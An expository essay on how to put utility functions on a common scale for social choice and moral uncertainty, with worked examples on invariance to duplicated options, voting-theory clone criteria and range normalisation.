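# Normalising utility functions and invariance to duplicated options

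## Why utilities need a common scale

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred of any two lotteries over the options has the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, and moral philosophers use them to describe how a moral theory ranks possible actions. Often someone needs to add several utility functions together, such as when a government's citizens want different things, or when a person finds two moral theories believable and has to act.

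Every utility function has its own arbitrary unit. Adding Ann's utilities to Bob's is meaningless without a conversion rate between their units, and it is far from obvious that such a rate already exists. A normalisation is a rule for setting one. Different rules lead to different choices, and under some rules the choice can change just because an option, or a set of preferences, is listed twice.

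### Where the numbers come from

Suppose Ann likes option A best and option C least, with B somewhere between. We can find B's place on the scale by giving A the number 1 and C the number 0, then offering her either B for certain or a lottery that yields A with probability q and C otherwise. We adjust q until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at q = 0.6, B has utility 0.6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) build a scale this way in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, using fruit as the options.

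The utility of every other lottery can be calculated from the same numbers. For example, Ann is indifferent between B and a 0.6 chance of A (otherwise C), so for her an even chance of A or B is equivalent to a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C. Its utility is 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. This substitution works only if Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory: she can compare any two lotteries, her comparisons are transitive, mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never reverses it, and a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

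The choice of 1 for A and 0 for C was arbitrary. Ann's preferences could equally be represented with A at 50 and C at 20, which would put B at 20 + 30 × 0.6 = 38. Each new number is 30 times the old one plus 20. Changing U to aU + b, with a positive, is called a positive affine transformation, and it preserves the ranking of every lottery. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The transformation also preserves ratios of differences. On both of Ann's scales, the step from B up to A is two thirds of the step from C up to B (0.4 against 0.6, and 12 against 18). But it can change the numbers themselves and the sizes of the differences between them, which is why decision theorists generally accept, as Carr notes in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, that these functions give no meaning to the claim that one step is bigger for Ann than for Bob.

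Bob's scale, built by the same method, will also run from 0 to 1, so the two scales will look comparable, which can be misleading. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, point out that using such end points to measure one person's utility does not by itself justify using them to compare two people's.

### What a weighted sum does with zeros and units

Let Bob's preferences run the other way from Ann's, and give each of them a weight of one half. A weight, written p_i for utility function i, is the share that function gets before any scaling, and the weights sum to 1. (The figures in this example are illustrative and the calculations are the text's own.)

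| Option | Ann | Bob | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

B wins. Adding 100 to all of Bob's numbers raises every sum by 50, so B still wins. Multiplying them by 10 makes the sums 0.5 for A, 3.3 for B and 5 for C, so C wins. Neither change alters Bob's preferences. The same is true of multiplying his numbers by any positive k, but A wins when k is below 2/3, B wins when it is between 2/3 and 3/2, and C wins when it is above 3/2.

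The algebra is short. Replace each U_i with a_i U_i + b_i. The gap between options x and y in the weighted sum becomes

Σ p_i a_i (U_i(x) − U_i(y)).

The b_i terms cancel because each adds the same amount to the utilities of x and y, but each a_i still multiplies person i's weight. Doubling Bob's utilities therefore has the same effect as doubling his weight relative to Ann's.

Avoiding sums means giving up at least one condition of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms above, the overall ranking obeys them too, and the overall ranking respects unanimity, then the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Unanimity means that a lottery at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The theorem does not determine the weights.

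Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that shows both halves of this result. Let Ann's and Bob's scales each run from 0 to 1, and let the overall scale run from 0, where both have their worst outcome, to 1, where both have their best. Suppose Ann might get something worth a to her, and Bob something worth s to him, in one of two coin tosses. In Together, heads gives both of them these things and tails gives both their worst outcome. In Apart, heads gives Ann her thing and Bob his worst outcome, and tails does the reverse. Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so by unanimity the tosses are equally good overall. Let w be the overall value when Ann is at the top of her scale and Bob is at the bottom of his, and let v be the overall value when their positions are reversed. Apart is then worth half of aw plus half of sv. Together is worth half the value of the joint outcome, where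 both get their things, because tails is worth 0. The joint outcome is therefore worth aw + sv.

Surprisingly, the addition follows from the probability calculus. But the weights w and v describe the overall ranking, and Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine them. Because the units of utility are arbitrary, one can even multiply w and v into the individual utilities and write the result as an unweighted sum, which makes it look stronger than it is. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts that on this point he reached at most a weighted utilitarianism. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also notes that nobody can separate the weights from the utilities within expected utility theory.

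Impartiality alone does not give utilities a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if swapping two people's levels of well-being always leaves an outcome equally good, then their well-being must get equal weight on a shared scale. But that principle makes sense only if their levels are already comparable.

### When one theory has the larger numbers

The same difficulty arises when one person gives weight to two moral theories. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average well-being of the people in them, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum, so the two can disagree about whether a small, happy population is better than a large, less happy one.

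| Option | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Few: 10 people at 8 each | 8 | 80 |
| Many: 10,000 people at 2 each | 2 | 20,000 |

Suppose a chooser has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism, and she adds their raw utilities, weighted by her credences. Few scores 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 80 = 8.72, and Many scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 201.98. Many scores higher only because of total utilitarianism, and it would do so as long as her credence in that theory was above about 0.03%. With populations in the billions, the threshold would be far lower.

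The two theories give the same number to any world with one person in it, which makes the raw numbers seem natural. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that total utilitarianism determines nearly every real decision about population if the theories are matched at one-person worlds, and average utilitarianism does if they are matched at worlds of 10^100 people. Dividing the total by N matches the theories at worlds of N people. With N = 3,320 in the example, the gap between Few and Many is 6 on both theories, so the theory with more than half the credence determines the choice. With N = 10^100, Few wins unless credence in average utilitarianism drops below roughly 3 × 10^−97.

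Carr describes several proposals for setting N from comparisons on which the theories agree. The philosopher Jacob Ross, for instance, looks for a pair of outcomes that two theories compare in the same way and makes the difference between those outcomes the common unit. But average and total utilitarianism agree about every comparison between worlds of equal size, so N depends on which pair is chosen. One-person worlds give N = 1, and worlds of eight billion people give N = 8 billion.

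Even when a common unit seems obvious, using it can give a tiny credence enormous influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both views put the same value on a life, she should lie only if doing so would save at least about 10^94 lives, which is 0.0001% of 10^100.

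### People and theories

Combining the utilities of several people has the same form as choosing when unsure between theories, and a method built for one carries over to the other. When combining people's utilities, each weight is a person's share of the group, and equal shares are the usual starting point. When choosing between theories, each weight is the chooser's credence in a theory, and there is no presumption that credences should be equal.

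The evidence available for comparing people also differs from the evidence for comparing moral theories. Fleurbaey and Zuber list ways of comparing people that do not depend on rescaling their preferences over lotteries, including counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice and asking people in surveys how satisfied they are. Surveys of this kind cannot be used on moral theories. People can also exaggerate their preferences to get more of what they want, a problem that does not arise when a single chooser weighs several theories. Fairness is clearly relevant to how a group treats its members, but much less so to how a person treats her hypotheses. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves raise the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly.

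Some theories may also rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. Carr calls the problem these theories raise the hard one and treats finding a common unit as easy by comparison. Rescaling cannot help with these theories because they have no unit to rescale, so what follows covers only theories that measure differences between options.

### The general form

Nearly every proposal fits one formula. Choose the option, or the lottery, that maximises

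Σ p_i U_i / s_i,

where s_i is the scale, the number that divides utility function i before the addition. In the population example, s_i was 1 for average utilitarianism and N for total utilitarianism.

If U_i is rewritten as aU_i + b, s_i must become a times as large, so that U_i / s_i changes only by an additive constant, which does not affect the choice. A utility function that gives every option the same number needs no scale, since it cannot affect the choice.

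In an individual normalisation, s_i depends only on U_i and the options. The best-known example is relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Dhillon and Mertens gave it an axiomatic basis in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). For options that are levels of consumption, Fleurbaey and Zuber propose setting s_i to the slope of U_i at the poverty line, so that an extra unit of consumption there counts equally for everyone. Under either normalisation, Ann's scale stays the same when Bob's preferences change or Carol joins the group.

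In a collective normalisation, s_i also depends on the other utility functions, and possibly on the weights. For example, a group might measure each member's gains relative to what would happen if its members failed to agree. That outcome depends on what everyone wants, so a new member can change the scale for people whose own preferences have not changed.

### What a normalisation is for

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three aims someone might have in proposing a common scale. She might be reporting a fact, for example that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. She might accept that the real distances differ but propose treating them as equal out of fairness. They give the example of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so intense that they would decide every outcome if everyone's real utilities were added up. Or she might hold that there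 is no fact to report and offer the scale as a convention, so that people can reach an equitable decision at all.

An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others, so it matters which one is being made. Luce and Raiffa, in an example that Fleurbaey and Zuber cite, consider small gambles over a dollar for a rich person and a poor one. A scale from 0 to 1 makes winning the dollar worth the same to both, which is hard to believe as a report of how much each would enjoy it. Defenders of the scale have answered that they never meant it as such a report, and that fairness requires treating everyone's best option as equivalent. One can still doubt that this is fair, but measuring the two people's enjoyment more accurately would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

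MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge scales by a principle of "equal say", the idea that theories with equal credence should in some sense have equal influence over what the chooser does. They disagree about whether this principle bears on how theories really compare. Someone who thinks that some theories have higher stakes than others will see no reason to equalise those stakes.

### The sceptics

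A long tradition holds that one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. Harsanyi (1955) began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by acknowledging that the older idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood criticism from the economists who followed Pareto. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons but reports that many modern economists reject them. He notes that much of economics can do without them, but that questions about equality and distribution cannot.

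The philosophers James Hudson and Edward Gracely have denied that comparisons between moral theories are ever possible, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. He writes that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and that "those units may be incomparable with one another". Carr gives the example of two theories, one on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, so nothing seems to make a comparison between them true. Philosophers who accept this have usually concluded that a chooser should not maximise a credence-weighted sum.

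Harsanyi answered that anyone whose overall ranking meets his conditions acts as if she made such comparisons, whether or not there are facts behind them. That is right, but it does not tell her which comparisons to act on. If the sceptical argument succeeds, it rules out a scale that is supposed to report facts. It does not rule out a scale proposed as fair or as a convention, but such a scale faces a different objection. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the apparent even-handedness of the 0-to-1 scale is no reason to choose it, because other systems have comparable symmetry. Anyone who adopts a scale without claiming that it is true needs some other reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

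## What counts as a duplicate, and what should not change

One reason to prefer a scale would be that it stays the same after unimportant changes, such as listing the same option twice. To test for this, we need to say exactly which changes are unimportant.

### A running example

Take three options and two utility functions, each with weight one half. (This example and the calculations on it are the text's own.)

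| Option | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

With scales s_1 and s_2, A scores 1/(2s_1), B scores 1/(2s_2) and C scores 0. A and B tie if the scales are equal. Otherwise, the option favoured by the function with the smaller scale wins. U1 and U2 contain the same three numbers in a different order, so there seems to be no reason for their scales to differ, and we can assume that A and B tie.

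If we now add an option A′ with the same value as A on both functions, U1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and U2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). This could happen if a clerk listed one proposal on the agenda under two reference numbers. Nobody's preferences have changed and no new outcome has become possible, so A and B should presumably still tie. But the average of U1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the average of U2 falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the spreads of the two functions now differ. Their best and worst values stay the same. Whether A and B still tie depends on which of these quantities we use to set the scale.

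### Changes to the options

Symmetry between options means that their labels don't matter. For any permutation σ of the options, replacing every U_i(x) with U_i(σ(x)) should leave each scale unchanged. In the original example, swapping A and B turns U1 into U2 and U2 into U1, so an individual normalisation must give them equal scales. A collective normalisation must do so too if it also ignores the order in which the functions are listed.

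*A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2017) makes the comparison using permutations, and a reader replied that it seemed to get its result without assuming anything. But symmetry assumes that the options have no structure beyond their utilities. If the options are plans such as "A if it rains, B otherwise", an arbitrary permutation scrambles the relations between the plans, which may not be harmless.

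Symmetry doesn't settle what happens after the copy arrives, because no permutation turns (1, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 0). That takes a separate condition. Call x′ a cloned option of x if U_i(x′) = U_i(x) for every utility function with positive weight. Invariance to cloned options requires that adding or removing x′ leave every s_i as it was. (Strictly, only the ratios between scales need to survive, since multiplying all of them by one number never affects the choice.)

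Whether two options are clones depends on the utility functions being considered. Two trains that arrive at the same minute are clones for passengers who care only about arriving, but not once someone who prefers the view from one of them joins the group. A stronger condition, independence of redundant alternatives, also covers options that are equivalent to a lottery over other options. This condition is relevant to range normalisation.

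Options can also multiply because the chooser will learn something before she acts. Suppose she sees a fair coin land before picking A or B, and no utility function depends on the coin. She now has four policies: A either way, B either way, A on heads and B on tails, or the reverse. Their expected utilities under U1 are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, whereas without the coin the only values were 1 and 0. The mixed policies are not clones of A or B, so invariance to cloned options doesn't cover them.

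The condition that covers this case is combining indistinguishable worlds. Suppose there are three worlds, with probabilities r_0, r_1 and r_2, and the chooser learns which one she is in before acting. Suppose also that each option in world 1 has a match in world 2, and that every utility function assigns the same value to both. The scales should then be the same as if there were only two worlds, with probabilities r_0 and r_1 + r_2. The definition includes world 0 because the stakes there may differ between utility functions. Without world 0, splitting one world into two identical ones might shrink every scale by the same factor, which would not change the choice.

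If a normalisation fails this condition, the choice depends on which irrelevant facts the chooser writes down. The chooser could always add more, such as another coin or the colour of the ink on the proposal, so this failure seems to me at least as serious as the clerk's mistake.

### Changes to the utility functions and their weights

Reflection requires U and −U to have the same scale. In the running example, −U1 is (−1, 0, 0), which represents the same preferences as (0, 1, 1). U1 describes someone who wants only A, and −U1 describes someone who wants only to avoid A. Under reflection, the two cancel exactly when their weights are equal. That sounds fair, but a scale that measures how much someone stands to gain over a typical option could reasonably treat them differently, because two of the three options completely satisfy the second person and only one satisfies the first.

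Proportional influence extends this to unequal weights. If U2 = −U1, their influences p_1/s_1 and p_2/s_2 should be in the ratio p_1 to p_2. For an individual normalisation, this is equivalent to reflection, because both conditions require equal scales. Under a collective normalisation, two opposed functions might cancel at equal weights but have influences in the ratio 81 to 1, rather than 9 to 1, when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If there are only two functions, the one with more weight wins either way, but the ratio matters when a third function could change the outcome.

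Utility functions can be duplicated just as options can. List U1 twice in the running example, with weight 1/4 each time, and leave U2 at 1/2. Splitting invariance requires that the result stay the same. In symbols, if copies of U_i with weights q_1, …, q_k adding up to p_i take its place, and their scales are t_1, …, t_k, then

q_1/t_1 + … + q_k/t_k = p_i/s_i,

and the scales of the other functions don't move. Every individual normalisation satisfies this: each copy gets the old scale and the weights add up. Collective normalisations can fail it, since the copies may affect everyone's scale.

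Splitting one function's weight is different from adding a new person who agrees with U1. If all three people then have equal weights, two thirds of the total weight favours A, so the tie should break. Commenters on *best utility normalisation method to date*, an online post proposing a collective normalisation, mentioned both ideas. One pointed out that adding an identical utility function changes the method's result, and another hoped for a version that would be "invariant under partitioning".

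Voting theory has a related but weaker condition called homogeneity. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, state it as the requirement that replicating the entire electorate does not change the outcome. Splitting invariance is stronger because it requires the outcome to stay the same even when we duplicate one utility function and not the others.

Finally, small changes in the inputs should have small effects. Continuity in weights requires each influence p_i/s_i to vary continuously with the weights, and to approach zero as p_i does. Continuity in utilities requires the scaled functions to vary continuously with U_i(x), including when two utility functions gradually become identical.

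Neither version can apply to the chosen option. With U1 = (1, 0), U2 = (0, 1) and equal scales, A wins whenever p_1 is above 1/2 and B wins whenever it is below, so the choice must jump at 1/2. Even the scaled functions must jump in one case. If U1 = (ε, 0, 0), its scale is proportional to ε, so the scaled function is the same for every positive ε, but at ε = 0 it becomes flat. Any method that removes arbitrary units has this jump, so continuity in utilities has to exempt functions that give every option the same utility.

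*intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares several individual normalisations and reports that all of them satisfy symmetry and continuity, so we need the conditions on reflection, clones and irrelevant worlds to tell them apart.

### Clones in elections

The clone condition comes from voting theory, where "clone" has a looser meaning. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age twelve against a girl named Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

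This is vote-splitting under plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. The Borda rule has the opposite defect. It gives a candidate one point for every candidate that a voter ranks lower, so adding a similar candidate just below an existing one raises the existing one's score. Suppose three voters rank B over A and two rank A over B (the figures are the text's own). B wins by 3 points to 2. If A′ is added and every voter ranks it immediately below A, B gets two points from each of the first three voters, for a total of 6. A gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7, and wins.

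Tideman calls a set of two or more candidates, but not all of them, clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone affects neither whether some member of the set wins nor whether any given outsider wins. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, motivate this by treating candidates as points in a space of attributes. Voters who see several candidates at the same point will never rank anyone between them, and the number of candidates at a point shouldn't affect which point wins.

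But candidates can be next to each other in every ranking and still be far apart in utility. In the earlier example, Ann ranks the options A, B, C, and Bob ranks them the other way round, with B worth 0.6 to each. Both rank A next to B, so A and B are voting clones. B and C are voting clones by the same test, even though A and C are as far apart as options can be. B is the compromise that won the weighted sum, and without it A and C tie, so it isn't a duplicate of either. A rule that responds to strength of preference should be sensitive to B's removal.

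A cloned option is a much stricter notion than a voting clone. Tideman calls the strict case "perfect clones", meaning candidates between whom no voter draws any distinction. He observes that approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, handles perfect clones correctly (given a suitable way of breaking ties) but not clones in general. Brandl and Brandt make a related point about rules that choose by lottery. Clones stand in the same relation to every other candidate, but voters can still prefer one clone to another. If two clones share a probability of 1/2 and two thirds of voters prefer the first, it seems natural to give the first 1/3 and the second 1/6. Independence of clones fixes only their total probability, and random dictatorship, for example, preserves only that total.

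Only two of the 13 voting rules Tideman examined are independent of clones. One is the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. While any clone remains, an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone, so the last remaining clone has the same total however many there were at the start. In the class election, Charlotte would have been eliminated first, and her 11 votes could have gone to Michelle. The other rule is GOCHA, which declares a tie whenever there is a majority cycle at the top. Two more rules are independent of pairs of clones but not of larger sets. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer later proved that the single transferable vote, which is the same as the alternative vote when electing one person, is the only runoff rule based on scores that has an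 independence-of-clones property.

Under the alternative vote, a candidate who would beat each rival head to head can lose, and moving a candidate up a ballot can make that candidate lose. Tideman therefore proposed ranked pairs, a rule that goes through the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. His proof that the rule is independent of clones excluded certain ties. Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample involving such ties, with nine voters and seven candidates, and repaired the rule by using a single voter's ranking to break ties.

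Ideally, if two separate electorates would both choose x, they would still choose x after merging. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild background conditions, no rule without lotteries can guarantee this and also be independent of clones.

### Near-duplicates

Tideman considered and rejected the approach of merging any clones first and then applying whatever rule one likes. The boundaries between outcomes would have "ragged edges", because a tiny change in the votes can stop two candidates from being clones, so that they are no longer merged.

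We could make any normalisation invariant to cloned options by deleting exact copies before computing the scale, but this would violate continuity in utilities. If A is worth 1 to U1 and A′ is worth 0.999, A′ is not an exact copy and counts in full. The scale then jumps when the value of A′ reaches 1 and A′ is deleted.

Voting clones are rarely exact in practice. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, manuscript, January 2026) measures how close two candidates are to being clones in two ways. They are α-deletion clones if removing a share α of the voters leaves only voters who rank them next to each other. They are β-swap clones if making them adjacent on every ballot takes at most β swaps of neighbouring candidates per voter on average. Two candidates can be close to clones by the first measure but far from it by the second. If nine voters out of ten rank them together and the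 tenth puts 98 others between them, α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8.

No rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can be independent of approximate clones, even if only one voter ranks another candidate between the clones. Suppose k voters rank a over b over c, k rank c over b over a, and one ranks a over c over b. All of them rank b and c next to each other, and all but one rank a and b next to each other. If a wins and we remove it, its near-clone b should win, but c beats b by k + 1 votes to k. If b wins and we remove it, c should win, but a beats c by the same margin. If c wins and we remove it, b should win, but a beats b, again by the same margin. The rule therefore fails whichever candidate wins, and we can bring α as close to zero as we like by making k large.

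A weaker condition requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can drop out without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. Delemazure shows that, with four or more candidates, the alternative vote, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which are all clone-independent, fail even this condition for every α or β above zero. It is not known whether any sensible rule satisfies it.

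Elections with three candidates are an exception, as long as the rule picks a single winner. The alternative vote then satisfies the weaker condition for α up to 1/3, and ranked pairs and Schulze's rule satisfy it for any α. Under these last two rules, removing a losing near-clone changes nothing if there is no majority cycle. If there is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, with a and b as the near-clones, then removing b makes c win and removing a makes b win, so one of the two removals is always consistent with the original result.

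Delemazure also looked at real rankings from 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure-skating competitions, and 2,581 small deliberation groups in which five people ranked four statements. None of the Scottish elections had exact voting clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. About 46% of the skating competitions had them, as did 36.5% of the deliberation groups, compared with 17.3% for random rankings of the same size as the groups'. The table gives the share of pairs for which removing either candidate left the result intact in the stronger sense. Near-clones here are pairs with α above zero and at most 0.2.

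| Rule | Deliberation, near-clones | Deliberation, all pairs | Scotland, near-clones | Scotland, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative vote | 85% | 62% | 94% | 76% |
| Ranked pairs | 83% | 62% | 94% | 78% |
| Borda | 71% | 54% | 84% | 72% |
| Plurality | 73% | 48% | 84% | 66% |

In the skating data, every rule passed for every near-clone pair, probably because the winners were clear. Elsewhere, the rules that handle exact clones also did better on near-clones, although they don't guarantee this. The weaker condition was less informative. In the deliberation data, the alternative vote violated it for 5% of pairs at α = 0.4 and only 3% at α = 1, where nobody ranked the two statements together. When two statements are far apart in the rankings, one is often a clear loser that can be removed without violating the condition.

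Near-clones are easier to handle with utilities than with rankings. If a scale is invariant to exact clones and continuous in utilities, adding a near-clone changes it only slightly, because the scale must approach its old value as the near-clone approaches an exact copy. The weighted sums will therefore barely change, though the choice may still flip if two options were almost tied.

### Why not ask for more

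One might want a stronger guarantee, that adding an option never affects how A compares with B. This condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities that each function assigns to those two.

Two numbers on an arbitrary scale contain almost no information. If we can look only at A and B, any utility function that assigns A the higher value can be rescaled to (1, 0), and any that assigns B the higher value can be rescaled to (0, 1). We could tell whether the preference was slight or intense only by comparison with a third option. The next example, also from the text, uses three functions with equal weights.

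| Option | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each function already runs from 0 to 1, and every option totals 1.9, so the three options tie. If we ignore C, V1 and V3 both rescale to (1, 0) on A and B, even though V1 prefers A by only 0.1, while V2 rescales to (0, 1). A therefore beats B by two to one. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Full independence would require us to keep all three results when all three options are available, but no ranking can do that because the results form a cycle.

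A collective normalisation has the same problem. In each pair, two functions favour one option and one favours the other. A rule that treats options alike and functions alike must settle all three pairs in the same way, so it produces this cycle, the reverse cycle, or three ties. Three ties would mean that one function always balances two opposing functions of the same weight. Zavist and Tideman present independence of clones as what remains of the stronger ideal after cycles rule it out.

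MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove a general result of this kind in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They call a normalisation narrow if it sets the scales afresh from the options in each decision. They show that every narrow method based on statistics such as the range or variance can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate decisions. They count this against narrow methods, though not necessarily as a decisive objection. They prefer broad methods, which average the range or variance over all the sets of options a chooser might face, weighting each set by her prior probability of facing it.

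Adding an option to today's list doesn't change a broad scale, so the clerk's mistake would do no harm. But someone still has to draw up the larger collection of possible decisions, and a method that counts options will give a different scale if that collection contains A twice.

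## Scaling by the range from worst to best

Range normalisation divides each utility function by the difference between its highest and lowest values, so s_i = max U_i − min U_i. If we also set the worst option's utility to 0, every function runs from 0 to 1, as Ann's and Bob's did.

In the running example, where U1 = (1, 0, 0) and U2 = (0, 1, 0), both scales are 1, and A and B tie at 0.5. When the clerk also lists A′, each function's highest value is still 1 and its lowest is still 0, so A and B still tie. The same is true for any number of copies of A, because a copy takes a value that is already on the list and so can't raise the maximum or lower the minimum.

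Range normalisation also passes the other tests (the calculations here are the text's own). Reflection holds because turning a function upside down swaps its best and worst options without changing the distance between them. Splitting invariance holds because each function's scale depends only on that function. With irrelevant worlds, the best policy picks the best option in every world and the worst policy picks the worst, so the range over policies is r_0R_0 + r_1R_1 + r_2R_2, where R_0, R_1 and R_2 are the ranges within the worlds. If worlds 1 and 2 match, then R_1 = R_2, and the sum equals the range for two worlds with probabilities r_0 and r_1 + r_2.

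Some other scale might pass these tests too, so they don't single out the range. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the range is the only possible basis for comparing people if utility represents strength of preference. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* lists several alternatives in response. A better argument for the range derives it from conditions on the social ranking.

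### The theorem of Dhillon and Mertens

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can respect unanimity, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that the result still holds when people have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the expected utility axioms. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions and found that only one method satisfies the weaker ones, which is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. Their main change was to let social preferences depend on how intense people's preferences are.

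In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) gives an example of what Arrow's condition forbids. Two people value three options at (1, 0, α) and (0, 1, α), where α is between 0 and 1. Neither person's ranking depends on α, so under Arrow's condition the social ranking can't depend on it either. But the third option is nearly worthless to both when α is 0.01 and nearly ideal for both when α is 0.99. Summing utilities ranks it last in the first case (0.02 against 1 for each of the other options) and first in the second (1.98 against 1).

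The replacement, independence of redundant alternatives, requires that people's preferences about redundant options not affect how society ranks the rest. An option is redundant if there is a single lottery over the remaining options that everyone finds exactly as good. In Brandl's example, the third option is redundant only at α = 0.5, where everyone finds it as good as an even chance of the other two, so the condition allows society's ranking to depend on α.

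A cloned option is the simplest redundant option, because A′ is equivalent to a lottery that yields A for certain. Dhillon and Mertens keep the list of options fixed and vary people's preferences, so they never add or remove an option, but we can get the same effect by reserving a fourth place on the list. Suppose everyone first values the fourth option exactly as they value C, and then exactly as they value A. The fourth option is redundant in both cases and preferences over A, B and C don't change, so society must rank A, B and C in the same way whichever option the clerk copied.

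Dhillon and Mertens defend the condition by pointing out that redundant options don't change which combinations of expected utilities society can achieve. Anyone who thinks only these combinations matter for welfare has to accept the condition.

Their other main conditions are anonymity, monotonicity and continuity. Anonymity means that swapping two people's preferences doesn't change society's preferences. Monotonicity means that society's preferences respond positively to each person's. Brandl uses a related version, which applies when Ann is indifferent between all options and society is indifferent between two of them. If Ann then comes to prefer one of those two, society must prefer it too.

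Continuity is harder to state, because relative utilitarianism violates the obvious version. In an example from *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), one person's utilities are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and another's are (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1). They add up to (1, 1 + 0.5ε, 1), so the second option wins for every positive ε. The social preference over lotteries is the same for all these values, but at ε = 0 it becomes complete indifference. An impossibility theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky shows that any anonymous method that respects unanimity has jumps of this kind, so Dhillon and Mertens had to use a more intricate definition. They couldn't leave continuity out, because their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many other people share her preferences.

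### Deriving the scale from a planner's choices

Börgers and Choo reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They imagine an observer who knows everyone's preferences and watches a social planner choose between lotteries. Suppose the planner is indifferent between two lotteries, p and q, which differ only for Ann and Bob. For Ann, moving from p to q is as bad as a drop from 0.7 to 0.5 in her chance of getting her best option rather than her worst. For Bob, it is as good as a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in his chance. (The numbers are the text's own.) The planner treats a loss of 0.2 of Ann's range as balanced by a gain of 0.4 of Bob's, so Bob's weight must be half of Ann's. Börgers and Choo call this ratio a revealed marginal rate of substitution.

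Such a rate doesn't always exist. If Ann and Bob have identical preferences, no choice benefits one at the other's expense. Börgers and Choo therefore assume that for each person there are two lotteries such that she prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. This requires more options than people.

They then require that the planner respect unanimity and that the rate between Ann and Bob depend only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. The second condition, separability, prevents the planner from giving extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual in their society. An invariance condition, a form of independence of redundant alternatives, prevents her from giving less weight to people whose tastes she disapproves of.

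To see why the second point holds, suppose Ann's best option is a, her worst is c, and b lies between them. By separability, her weight doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so we can assume everyone else is indifferent between a, b and c. Then b is redundant, because some lottery over a and c is as good as b for Ann, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann changes her mind about where b lies between a and c, b is still redundant, though the matching lottery may be different. Her weight must therefore stay the same.

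We can change Ann's preferences completely by repeating this step. In Börgers and Choo's illustration, five such changes turn the utilities (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0) into (0.1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.2). Each step changes the utility of one option while another option stays at 1 and another at 0, so the third option has to rise to 1 before the first can fall to 0.1. Ann's weight stays the same throughout, so it can't depend on her preferences. Anonymity then implies that everyone has the same weight.

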